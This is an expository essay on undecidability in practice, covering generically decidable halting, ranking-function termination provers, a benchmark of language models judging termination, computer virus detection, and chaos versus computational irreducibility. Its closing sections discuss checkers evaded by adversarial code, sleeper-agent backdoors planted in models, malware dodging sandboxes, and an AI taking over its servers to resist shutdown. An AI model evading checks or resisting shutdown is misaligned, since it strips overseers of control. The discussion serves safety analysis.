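Undecidability means that every halting checker fails on some programs. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, points out that each checker fails on infinitely many, because repairing one failure always leaves another. Those programs might still be rare, since an infinite set can be a tiny share of the whole. For example, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but only one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million is a square.

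A problem is *generically decidable* if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and the share of instances it answers tends to 1 as the instances get larger. The algorithm may run forever on the rest.

### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006) that halting is generically decidable for one standard kind of Turing machine. The tape of these machines has a left end, where the head starts, and continues forever to the right. If the head moves left from the first square, it falls off the tape, and the computation ends but does not count as halted.

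The algorithm runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. If the machine halts or falls off before repeating a state, the algorithm decides whether it halts. Otherwise the algorithm gives no answer.

This nearly always works because the head of a machine with randomly chosen rules takes a random walk until the machine repeats a state. Each time the machine enters a new state, the head is equally likely to move left or right, because nothing so far has depended on that state's rules. A random walk that starts at the edge of the tape is certain to fall off eventually, and a machine with many states usually takes long enough to repeat one that the head falls off first.

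Half of all machines fall off the tape on their first move, and about 73% of large ones do so within eight steps. By a rough calculation, the algorithm gives no answer for about 8% of machines with 10,000 states and 0.8% of those with 100 million.

The algorithm succeeds because most of these machines do almost nothing, so the theorem has little bearing on useful programs. Valmari describes such cases as "an anomaly stealing the result". The same method works for other undecidable questions, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs.

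The proof also depends on the type of tape, because a tape that is endless in both directions has no edge for the head to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence unsatisfactory. For any type of tape, they can guarantee only that an algorithm decides halting for about 13.5% of machines, namely those with no rule that leads to the halting state. A random rule avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), and a machine has 2n rules, so the share of such machines tends to 1/e².

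How often halting is easy to decide also depends on how programs are written as text. If every text counts as a C++ program, nearly all programs fail to compile, so halting is easy to decide for them. Valmari imagines a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Any C++ program can be rewritten in this language, yet a checker that only counts spaces is right about almost every text.

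One response is to make the definition stricter. *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (2014) argues that a problem should count as generically decidable only if it remains so no matter how an algorithm renumbers its instances, a condition that halting does not meet.

### Copies of every program

Rybalov (2007) proved in *On the strongly generic undecidability of the Halting Problem* that, even for machines that can fall off the tape, the share of machines for which an algorithm fails to decide halting cannot shrink to zero exponentially fast.

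The proof uses the fact that every machine has many larger copies. For example, if a five-state machine M is given 995 more states that it can never enter, the new machine behaves exactly like M, whatever rules the extra states have. About one in 10³⁶ of all 1,000-state machines is such a copy of M. That is far more than an exponentially small share such as 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 1 in 10³⁰¹).

Suppose an algorithm never answers wrongly and the share of machines it leaves unanswered shrinks exponentially with machine size. For large enough sizes, the unanswered machines are too few to include all the copies of M. We could run the algorithm on larger and larger copies, alternating between them, until it answered for one. That answer would also be correct for M. Since this works for every M, it would solve the halting problem.

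The copies compute the same function as M, so the same argument applies to other semantic properties. In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) prove a version of Rice's theorem for sets whose share tends to 1 exponentially fast. They also construct problems that are undecidable on every set whose share tends to 1, regardless of how fast.

A small change in the encoding can make the halting problem generically undecidable. *On the generic undecidability of the halting problem for normalized Turing machines* (2017) proves this for machines whose tables may not mention high-numbered states near the beginning. This restriction doesn't reduce what the machines can compute, but Hamkins and Miasnikov's result doesn't hold for these machines.

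### Languages that waste little space

Most of the positive results depend on wasteful languages, in which most programs are trivial. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, study programs without input in *optimal* languages, which waste almost nothing. For every other language, there is a constant c such that any output of an n-bit program in that language is also the output of some program of at most n + c bits in the optimal language.

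In an optimal language, no algorithm is right about almost all programs. For each algorithm there is a positive share of programs on which it gives a wrong answer or none, and its failures never fall below this share once the programs are long enough. Allowing the algorithm to make random choices does not help. The proof measures how much information a good halting checker would provide:

1. Let H be the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H can run all these programs in alternation until H of them have halted, then write down the first text that none of them has output. By construction, no program of n bits or fewer outputs this text. Describing H must therefore take about n bits, since otherwise a short program could compute H and output the text.
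2. Suppose that an algorithm fails on only 1 in 2ᵈ of these programs. We can wait until it has answered for all the others and count the yes answers. This count is close to H, and about n − d more bits are enough to correct it.
3. We have now described H in about n − d bits, plus a fixed number for the algorithm and a few for d. If d is large, this is fewer than H requires, which is a contradiction.

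Bienvenu and colleagues also prove that there is a single error rate above zero that every algorithm reaches or exceeds at infinitely many program lengths. An algorithm may do much better at other lengths, since for any error rate above zero, some algorithm stays below it at infinitely many lengths.

These theorems do not automatically apply to languages that programmers use. An optimal language must be able to store raw data in a program very densely, but in a C++ text string, for example, a quotation mark takes up more than one character. Valmari could not determine whether C++ meets a weaker condition that would also guarantee a fixed share of hard programs.

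Even within one language, how often halting is hard to decide can depend on what input the programs receive. Suppose that a compiler ignores everything after the end of a program. Most long texts then consist of a fairly short program followed by junk. If the programs run on an empty input, a finite table with the right answers for short programs can therefore cover any chosen share of texts below 100%, such as 99%. If each program instead receives its own full text as input, junk included, Valmari proves that every checker fails on at least some fixed share of programs at infinitely many sizes.

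### Programs that halt late

Another approach is to run a program for a long time and, if it hasn't halted, conclude that it probably never will. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives an argument that seems to support this. If a short program p halts after t steps, then "run p and count the steps" is a short description of t. But most very large numbers have no short description, so a short program can halt late only at unusual times. They prove that beyond roughly 2²ᴺ steps, the times at which any N-bit program can halt become extremely rare among all times.

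To turn this into a probability of halting, they assume that running times follow some probability distribution that an algorithm can compute. They can then calculate how long to wait before the chance of a later halt falls below, say, one in a million. However, every such distribution already makes very long runs unlikely, so the low chance of a later halt comes in large part from the assumption.

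The result is less encouraging if we count programs instead of times. Suppose we want to wait until at most 1 in 2ᵏ programs will halt later. Bienvenu and colleagues show that in an optimal language we must wait roughly as long as the slowest halting program of k bits runs. That running time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, so no algorithm can calculate a long enough wait for every k.

Calude and Stay also explain why their method is no use for testing mathematical conjectures. On one universal machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long, so their threshold would be more than 10²⁰⁹⁷ steps. A different universal machine could have a one-bit instruction for the same search, which would make the threshold tiny without adding evidence about the conjecture.

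### Proving that a loop ends

Real programs differ from randomly chosen ones in that their programmers usually have a reason to expect each loop to end, and a tool may be able to find that reason. The standard method is still the one Turing described in 1949. It uses a *ranking function*, which assigns a whole number to each state of the program. If the number falls on every pass through a loop and can't go below 0, the loop must end.

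Here is a loop adapted from Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko's *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006). All the variables are whole numbers:

```
while x < y:
    if z > x:
        x = x + 1
    else:
        z = z + 1
```

Neither y − x nor y − z falls on every pass, because each pass changes only x or only z. But we can combine them into the ranking function (y − x) + max(y − z, 0). There are two cases:

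- If z is greater than x, then x goes up by 1, so the first term falls by 1 and the second stays the same.
- Otherwise z is at most x, and x is less than y, so y − z is positive. Since z goes up by 1, the second term falls by 1 and the first stays the same.

If x and z start at 0 and y at 3, the ranking function starts at 6, and the loop ends after exactly six passes.

Finding one function for a complicated loop is difficult. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko built a tool at Microsoft Research called Terminator that looks for a collection of simpler ones instead. It begins with an empty collection and repeats these steps:

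1. Search for a way of going round a loop, once or several times, during which no function in the collection falls.
2. If there is none, report that the program terminates.
3. If there is one, look for a simple function that falls along this particular path, and add it to the collection.
4. If the tool cannot find such a function, report the path as a possible endless loop.

For the loop above, y − x and y − z are enough. Terminator has to consider several passes together because checking each pass separately would not be enough. Suppose a loop lowers a by 1 and raises b by 1 on one pass, then does the reverse on the next. Either a or b falls on every pass, but after two passes both are back at their starting values, so the loop can go on forever.

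In *Proof Pearl*, Hurd formally proved in higher-order logic that if Terminator's analysis succeeds, the program terminates.

### Terminator on Windows drivers

Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers of up to 35,000 lines. A driver has to return control to the operating system after each request, so an endless loop in one can make a device or the whole computer stop responding.

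Terminator made 73 reports, of which 8 were bugs that Windows developers confirmed and 65 were false alarms. It made no reports for seven drivers. The largest driver took 44 hours to analyse. Most false alarms came from loops that step through a linked list, because Terminator had no way to measure how much of the list was left.

One of the real bugs was in a serial port driver. A loop read data until it had filled a buffer, each time adding the number of bytes another driver reported delivering to a running total. If the other driver reported success but delivered 0 bytes, the total never increased and the loop could run forever. Terminator produced a 2,531-step path showing how this could happen.

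Many programmers had assumed that undecidability made a tool for proving termination impossible. A 2011 column in Communications of the ACM describes how unsolvability had once seemed to its author "an insurmountable wall", and quotes Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko's statement that "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible".

However, the driver results do not show that hard programs are rare in general, because the loops Terminator handled well mostly ended for simple reasons. It failed on linked lists for lack of a suitable ranking function, a problem that better engineering can fix.

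### Language models on a termination benchmark

Language models can also judge whether programs terminate. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether each of 2,328 C programs halts on every possible input. The programs came from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. About two-thirds of them halt on every input.

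The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always terminates | +2 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid proof | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always terminates | −32 |

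Under these rules, answering "terminates" is worthwhile only for someone more than 94% sure. Sultan and colleagues therefore generated 20 answers from each model for every program, drew ten at random, and counted any disagreement among the ten as "unknown". The maximum total score, with program categories weighted equally, was 4,079.

| System | Score from one answer | Score when ten answers must agree |
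|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verification tool) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (verification tool) | 3,334 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON, but only when ten answers had to agree. With a single answer per program, both scored below UAutomizer. The verification tools ran under fixed time and memory limits and the models did not, so the comparison does not account for differences in computing resources.

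The single answers were still very accurate. The *F1 score* combines how often a model is right when it gives a certain answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 1. Both models scored 0.98 for terminating programs. For non-terminating programs, GPT-5 scored 0.97 and Claude 0.96.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. To prove that a program can run forever, they had to describe a cycle of program states that it can repeat without end. UAutomizer then checked the description. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" answers came with a valid proof, and 40.7% of Claude's. (The competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers confirms it, so these figures may be slightly too low.)

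The competition's answer format was part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simple condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative and y is 0", that describes exactly when a program runs forever. On 40 short programs, Claude's first answer was right 87% of the time in this format and 80% of the time in the competition's. On 40 programs with products or squares of variables, it was right 77% of the time.

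The scoring requires no proof that a program terminates, so most of the models' points came from unsupported answers, which are useful for finding bugs but don't amount to verification. PROTON also gives some answers without proof. It proves that a program runs forever when it can, but otherwise it may answer "terminates" after a check that gives high confidence, not proof.

The models made more mistakes on longer programs. GPT-5 made almost none on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of programs that run several tasks at once. The benchmark is public, so the models might have seen the answers in training. Sultan and colleagues think this probably doesn't explain the results, partly because renaming variables and functions in a related benchmark made no difference.

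OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which could probably score much higher. But any model with a limit on its output is an algorithm that always stops, so it must answer wrongly or say "unknown" for some programs.

### Which programs training selects

For a trained network, the halting question concerns only the agent loop and any code the agent writes, and developers can settle it by limiting the number of steps. They still have to verify what the agent does within that limit, and would like to know whether this is typically easy or hard for trained systems.

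Theorems about random programs don't establish how hard real programs are to verify. Nearly all possible settings of a language model's weights produce gibberish, and training finds one of the rare exceptions. A verifier could work for 99.9999% of settings and still fail on every model anyone would want to use.

Results on drivers and benchmark programs are not a reliable guide to neural networks either, because people wrote most of that code. A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it should end, and Terminator only has to find that reason, even if the code doesn't state it. Ordinary training improves a network's outputs whether or not a short proof about them exists. The small transformers discussed earlier had learned a simple method, but proving that they were accurate still took a lot of computation because of irregularities in their weights.

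Developers can also make verification easier by rewarding it during training. De Palma and colleagues, for example, trained image classifiers to be easy to verify, although this lowered their accuracy. Developers could train a coding agent to put a counter in every loop, or to submit a ranking function with its code.

The danger is greater when training rewards passing a check that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a checker mistakenly passes 1% of unsafe programs, and a search generates 1,000 unsafe programs along with many safe ones. About ten of the unsafe programs will pass. If the search then keeps whichever passing program does best on some task, and unsafe shortcuts help with that task, it may well keep one of those ten. The 1% error rate was accurate for the generated programs, but it is little help in estimating the chance that the selected program is unsafe. A sound verifier prevents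 this because it never passes an unsafe program, however many the search generates, though it may give no answer for some programs.

An adversary, such as a virus writer, can choose hard cases. SV-COMP's programs come from community contributions and are not designed to be adversarial, and Sultan and colleagues left tests with adversarial rewrites to future work. One such rewrite, modeled on the program N from the proof of Rice's theorem, makes a program search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and run its harmful part only if it finds one. A sound checker that cannot settle the conjecture will not pass the program, but a checker that relies on resemblance to earlier programs may.

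## Computer virus detection

Antivirus companies have worked for about forty years against virus writers who deliberately make their programs hard to detect. A theorem has ruled out a perfect virus detector for all of that time, so the industry's record is evidence of how much such a theorem matters in practice.

### Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen wrote an early virus in November 1983 as an experiment for a computer security seminar. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. Whenever somebody runs an infected program, the virus can use that person's permissions to spread. In five trial attacks on a Unix system, Cohen's virus gained all system rights in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. The administrators then banned further experiments.

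The definition does not require a virus to be harmful. One of Cohen's examples is a virus that asks permission and then compresses the programs it infects to save disk space.

Cohen first published the undecidability proof in 1984. It applies the diagonal construction to a supposed detector `is_virus`, which always stops and is always right:

```
contradictory_virus():
    if is_virus(contradictory_virus) == "no":
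        copy contradictory_virus into another program
```

If the detector flags the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so the result is a false alarm. If the detector does not flag it, the program spreads, so the detector has missed a virus.

Rice's theorem does not quite cover virus detection, because whether a program copies itself depends on its text as well as its behavior. Suppose two different programs, p and q, both write the text of p into other files. They behave identically, but only p makes exact copies of itself. A reduction from the halting problem still proves that virus detection is undecidable. A program that simulates machine M on input x and then copies itself into another file is a virus if and only if M halts on x. This program does not contain a detector, so the result would hold even if virus writers had no access to the detectors they face.

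Cohen argues that monitoring what programs do does not avoid the problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by the definition above, but this use is legitimate. Whether a run of the compiler spreads anything unwanted depends on the code being compiled, so a monitor would have to analyze that code first.

Leonard Adleman, who had suggested the name "virus" to Cohen, proved a stronger result from a different definition in *An Abstract Theory of Computer Viruses* (1988). He modelled a virus as a computable function that turns every program into an infected version. In any given situation, the infected version either does the same damage whatever the original program was, or behaves like the original except that it may infect other programs. This is a semantic property of the program that does the infecting, so Rice's theorem applies directly. Adleman proved that deciding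 whether a program is a virus is exactly as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, so no algorithm can confirm all the viruses or all the non-viruses. Under Cohen's definition, an algorithm can eventually confirm any virus by running it until it infects something. Adleman concluded that protection based on detecting viruses was unlikely to succeed.

### A virus that no program detects

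Cohen also wrote that for any particular virus, some detection scheme can catch it. His first sample virus marks each infected file with the line "1234567", so a detector only has to look for that line. If an attacker changes the mark to "123456", the defender can look for the new mark.

Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that this is not always true if false alarms count as errors. They describe a virus that no algorithm detects perfectly, even if its designer has a copy and understands it completely. One form of the virus looks like this:

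```
w():
    if check(w) == "yes": stop
    write a copy of w in which the body of check is a random program

check(p):
    return "no"
```

This is consistent with the fact that any single program is easy to classify, because Chess and White use "virus" for a set of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. Their set contains every program with the form of `w` whose `check` routine, when run on that program's own text, finishes with an answer other than "yes". Such a program then writes copies with a new, random `check` routine, so its descendants can include every other member. Programs of the same form whose `check` answers "yes" or runs forever never write a copy, so they are harmless and do not belong to the set.

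An algorithm that detects this virus must correctly classify infinitely many programs by what the arbitrary routine each one contains does. As in Cohen's proof, any proposed detector fails on the program that uses that detector as its `check` routine.

The result also holds under a looser definition of detection that lets the detector give any answer about programs infected with other viruses. It does not depend on randomness, because a second version of the virus goes through all possible routines in numerical order.

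However, Chess and White point out that a detector could flag every program with the form of `w`. It would catch every member of the set, and it would raise false alarms only on odd, useless programs that nobody has on a computer. They conclude that the virus is undetectable only in the strict formal sense.

### Recognising variants of bounded length

Real scanners look for variants of known viruses, which have a limited length. Spinellis (2003) proved in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* that this can be hard too. The proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula with n variables, a counter that starts at 0 and a flag that starts as "false". Each time the virus copies itself, it does the following:

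1. It reads the binary digits of the counter as true-or-false values for the variables.
2. If these values satisfy the formula, it sets the flag to "true" in the copy. Once the flag is true, it stays true.
3. It adds 1 to the counter, unless the counter has reached 2ⁿ.

A file with the flag set to "true" and the counter at 2ⁿ is a descendant of the original virus if and only if some choice of values satisfies the formula. A fast and perfectly accurate detector for such viruses would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. For the formula "(p or q) and not p", the virus reaches that form after four generations, because the formula is true when p is false and q is true.

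Here too, a detector that ignores the flag and the counter would be fast and catch every real variant. It would raise false alarms only on files that contain the virus's code but could not have descended from it, and no user would mind those.

### What defenders did instead

An antivirus program works as a verifier for the property "is not malicious". (The industry now deals with all *malware*, or malicious software, most of which does not infect other programs.) The main methods always stop, so each has to give up soundness, completeness or both:

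| Method | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Searches files for byte sequences from known malware | Soundness, because it misses malware that nobody has analysed; short signatures also cause false alarms |
| Heuristics and machine learning | Looks for features that are more common in malware than in other software | Soundness and completeness |
| Sandboxed execution | Runs the program in an isolated environment for a limited time and watches it | Soundness, because the program may do harm later; completeness as well if harmless programs behave in similar ways |
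| Integrity checks | Compares a checksum of each program, a short number computed from its text, with an earlier one | Completeness, because legitimate updates also raise alarms |
| Allow-lists | Runs only programs that somebody has approved | Completeness, because it blocks every other harmless program |
| Code signing | Checks that a known publisher signed the program and that nobody has changed it since | Soundness, because a publisher can be malicious or lose its key; completeness, because much harmless software is unsigned |

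An integrity check is sound against infection only if the program was clean to begin with, and it can't be used to assess new software. An allow-list is sound only if whoever approves the programs judges them correctly.

Several of these methods are nearly as old as the theorem. A guide by Spafford, Heaphy and Ferbrache (1989) already covers signatures, checksums, access monitors and quarantine.

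To avoid signature detection, virus writers encrypted the body of the virus with a different key in each copy, so that only the short decryption routine stayed the same. *Polymorphic* viruses vary that routine too, and *metamorphic* viruses rewrite their whole code by adding, reordering and replacing instructions. This leaves scanners with less fixed code to search for, and short patterns can also match harmless data. Spinellis notes that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any given four-byte pattern by chance.

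Sandboxes help detect encrypted viruses, which have to decrypt themselves before they can do anything. But a virus can wait, as Cohen foresaw with an example that does nothing until a certain date. Some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. Code signing failed to stop the Stuxnet worm in 2010, because its makers had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

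Cohen's proof puts the detector inside the virus, but attackers can instead buy the antivirus program and change their malware until the program misses it. This is one reason antivirus companies now keep part of the detector on their own servers, where attackers can't reverse-engineer it.

### How well detection works

The Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives regularly runs real malware on computers protected by commercial products. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer products and 10,000 recent samples. The products stopped 99.79% of the samples on average, ranging from 99.09% to 99.98%.

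The methods complement each other. Scanning files without an internet connection caught 91.2% of the samples on average and missed about 880. Scanning with access to the companies' servers reduced this to about 320. The testers then ran the remaining samples so that the products could react to their behaviour, and only about 21 infected the computer.

The products also raised between 2 and 54 false alarms each on a collection of clean files, with an average of 14. More false alarms did not generally mean better protection. Kaspersky stopped 99.97% of the malware with 2 false alarms, while Panda stopped 99.17% with 54. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) points out that a company can easily achieve high detection rates if it doesn't mind false alarms, and that no test can cover every legitimate file.

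False alarms can do serious damage. In 2010, an update from McAfee wrongly flagged an essential part of Windows XP as a virus, and computers around the world stopped working properly.

These rates are probably too optimistic for new malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and ran the test at the beginning of March, so the companies had about a month to analyse them. (The testers did make the test slightly harder by removing some older samples that every product caught.)

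Files that automated tools can't classify go to human experts, who work out what the code does. Microsoft announced an AI agent for this work, called Project Ire, in August 2025. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the agent uses language models together with decompilers and other analysis tools, and records the evidence for each conclusion. Microsoft tested it on two sets of files:

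| | Windows drivers from public collections | Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other tools couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of flagged files that were malicious) | 98% | 89% |
| Recall (share of malicious files that it flagged) | 83% | 26% |
| Share of harmless files that it flagged | 2% | 4% |

The second test is more informative because it uses the files Microsoft needs help with. The agent missed about three-quarters of the malware in this test. The figures imply that slightly more than half of the files were malicious, and the 89% precision depends on that mix. If only 1% had been malicious, the agent would have flagged about 26 malicious files and 396 harmless ones in every 10,000, a precision of about 6%.

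Even so, catching a quarter of the malware that nothing else could classify is useful, and today's stronger models may catch more. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, a Microsoft manager describes several cases in which the agent disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right.

Microsoft also notes that nobody can compute whether a verdict of "malicious" is correct, so experts need to review the agent's conclusions. This is partly because of undecidability, but mostly because "malicious" has no formal definition. For example, a company's support staff or a thief may use remote-control software.

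Attackers use AI too. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) mentions a state-linked group that used Claude Code to automate up to 90% of an espionage campaign in 2025. Of the 14 business products in that test, 11 passed. In its 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft writes that AI is speeding up both attack and defence.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

Adleman's forecast was too pessimistic. The theorems still hold, but virus detection is useful enough that Microsoft's Defender alone runs on more than a billion devices. Chess and White describe the theorems' practical effect more accurately. Experts can dismiss, without studying the method, any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown. The same reasoning rules out a tool that correctly certifies or rejects every possible AI agent, but it does not rule out one that works on the agents people build.

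Some AI security work already resembles virus scanning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can plant hidden behaviour in a model, and that advanced AI agents can spot such changes.

AI developers have one advantage over antivirus companies, which have to judge finished programs written by strangers. A developer can choose how to build and train a system, limit what it may do, and refuse to deploy it until there is a proof or other good evidence that it is safe.

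AI verifiers have fewer real examples to test their methods on than antivirus developers do. AV-Comparatives can measure an antivirus program's detection rate because it has 10,000 pieces of real malware, but there is no similar collection of AI systems that have caused catastrophes. Researchers can train models to misbehave and test whether a method detects them, but a method that works on those models may fail on one that developed a dangerous tendency without being deliberately trained to.

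The biggest difference is that antivirus protection relies on recovery. When new malware gets through, companies analyse samples from the first victims and send an update that protects everyone else. The victims clean their computers or restore backups. This can be difficult. Cohen notes that a program may be reinfected right after it is cleaned, and that old backups may contain a virus that waited a long time before doing damage. But recovery is usually possible, even after severe attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware brought down the shipping company Maersk's computer systems, and Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

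Many AI failures are also recoverable. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, its owner can restore the folder from a backup and the developer can fix the agent. But a backup would not undo the harm if an AI system had helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or had taken control of its own servers and prevented people from shutting it down. A detector that misses 21 cases in 10,000, which is very good when the misses are recoverable, may be far from good enough if even one of them is not.

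For failures of that kind, allow-lists and isolation are better models than virus scanners, because they don't depend on recognising what is dangerous. Cohen considered isolation the only provably safe policy against viruses, since a virus can't reach a computer that receives nothing from outside, but he thought it unacceptable for anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Isolating an AI system has a similar drawback, because an agent that can't affect anything outside its sandbox can't do most of the work people want from it.

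## Undecidability, unpredictability, chaos and computational irreducibility

People who doubt that anyone can make AI safe often say that it is unpredictable. This can mean four different things:

| Idea | What makes prediction hard | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No algorithm answers every question of a certain kind | Asking about fewer systems; exact data and faster computers don't help |
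| Chaos | Small errors in the starting state grow fast | More exact measurements |
| Computational irreducibility | No method is much quicker than running the system | A faster computer, or patience |
| Unpredictability to an observer | The observer knows less or reasons less well than the system | A better-informed or more capable observer |

A system can have one of these features without the others, and people can often prove useful things about it anyway.

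### A chaotic system with a guarantee

One simple process repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and about 0.04 after ten steps, while starting from 0.301 gives about 0.62 after ten. A small error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so predicting step 1,000 requires knowing that value to about 300 decimal places, which is more exact than any measurement.

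Even so, x never leaves the range from 0 to 1. The formula 4x(1 − x) equals 1 − (2x − 1)². If x is between 0 and 1, so is the square, and therefore so is the next value. This proof covers every starting value in the range and any number of steps. Long-run averages are predictable too. For almost every starting value, a third of later values lie below 1/4.

The system also has a shortcut. If x = sin²θ, the next value is sin²(2θ), so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). Anyone who knows the starting value precisely enough can calculate step 1,000 without calculating the 999 steps before it.

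### Undecidable even from an exact start

Cristopher Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that the long-run fate of a moving particle can be undecidable even if its starting position and speed are known exactly. He did this by storing a Turing machine's tape in the digits of two numbers.

Suppose the tape reads 2 7 3 1 5 and the machine is scanning the 3. Let x contain the digits to the left, nearest first, and let y contain the scanned digit and those to its right. Then x = 0.72 and y = 0.315. If the machine replaces the 3 with an 8 and moves right, the new values are:

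- x = (0.72 + 8)/10 = 0.872
- y = 10 × 0.315 − 3 = 0.15

Each step of the machine is therefore a simple movement of a point. If a separate region of space stands for each internal state, the point can carry out an entire computation. Moore proved that a particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can do the same. For a universal machine, deciding whether the particle ever enters the region for "halted" is the halting problem.

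Multiplying by 10 magnifies errors, as in a chaotic system, but errors do not cause the undecidability. Noise would destroy the undecidability by wiping out the distant digits that hold most of the tape. Moore's result, like the earlier one about ReLU networks that interact with an environment, needs numbers with unlimited precision.

### Systems without a known shortcut

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), the physicist Stephen Wolfram observed that one can always calculate what a physical system will do by simulating every step. He conjectured that for most complex systems there is no quicker way, and called this *computational irreducibility*.

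Wolfram's main examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest are rows of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255. Under rule 30, a white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black only if its left neighbour is white. This rule produces a pattern that looks random, even from a single black cell. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of a given cell at a given step, according to *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011).

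The colour of any cell after a million steps is still decidable, because an algorithm can run the automaton for that long. Undecidability can arise only for questions without a time limit, such as whether a pattern ever dies out. Some automata, including rule 110, can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question of this kind about them.

Irreducibility is hard to define exactly. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes it intuitively as "there is no formula that directly gives step n". A stricter definition requires every method of computing step n to pass through all the earlier states. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out that this is too strict, because a program could run an automaton with black and white swapped and swap them back at the end. It would avoid the original states without saving any time. They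 therefore also count methods that stay close to the original path, and prove that if a system is irreducible in their sense, no method is faster than simulating it.

Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible. The closest general result is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which states that with more time, computers can solve more problems. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The proof uses a program that contradicts its input:

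```
contradict(p):
    run p on its own text for n² steps, where n is the length of p
    if p has returned "yes" by then: return "no"
    else: return "yes"
```

Suppose a program gave the same answers as `contradict` within n² steps. On its own text, it would have to return the opposite of what it returns. So no such program exists. `contradict` itself takes a little longer than n² steps, because simulating p and counting its steps adds work. (A full proof also has to deal with constant factors.)

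Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no method can speed up a universal machine by much more than a factor of log² n. A predictor that works for every program is therefore hardly faster than running the program. A particular program may still have a large shortcut, as the formula sin²(2ⁿθ) illustrates.

Zenil and colleagues looked for shortcuts experimentally by running 1,684 three-state Turing machines on 21 inputs each, for up to 1,000 steps per input. When a machine had not halted by then, they used a program that recognises number sequences to predict the missing result from the others. After some improvements, the program failed on only eight machines, or 0.47%. One of these ran for 894,481,409 steps before halting. The machines were tiny, so this is weak evidence about larger programs, but it does not suggest that shortcuts are rare.

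### Coarse predictions

People rarely need to know every detail of a system's future. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a simple cellular automaton could predict the large-scale behaviour of a complicated one. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that would update these values correctly without using the individual cells.

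Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. A white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black, and a black cell stays black only if both neighbours are. If we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black when all three of its cells are, the blocks follow the much simpler rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now.

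Three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row, so long black stretches lose two cells at every step. If the longest stretch at the start has 101 cells, we can conclude without simulating the individual cells that there are never three black cells in a row from step 50 onwards.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 automata. They failed for the other 16, including rule 30, and could not tell whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something more fundamental. Even a successful coarse description may be as complicated as the original. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 known to be irreducible, and the simple description they found for it captures very little, only that the pattern 01010 (with 1 for black) never appears after the first moment.

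In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that nearly every automaton has a simple coarse description if the blocks are large enough. But larger blocks can leave out more of what people want to know.

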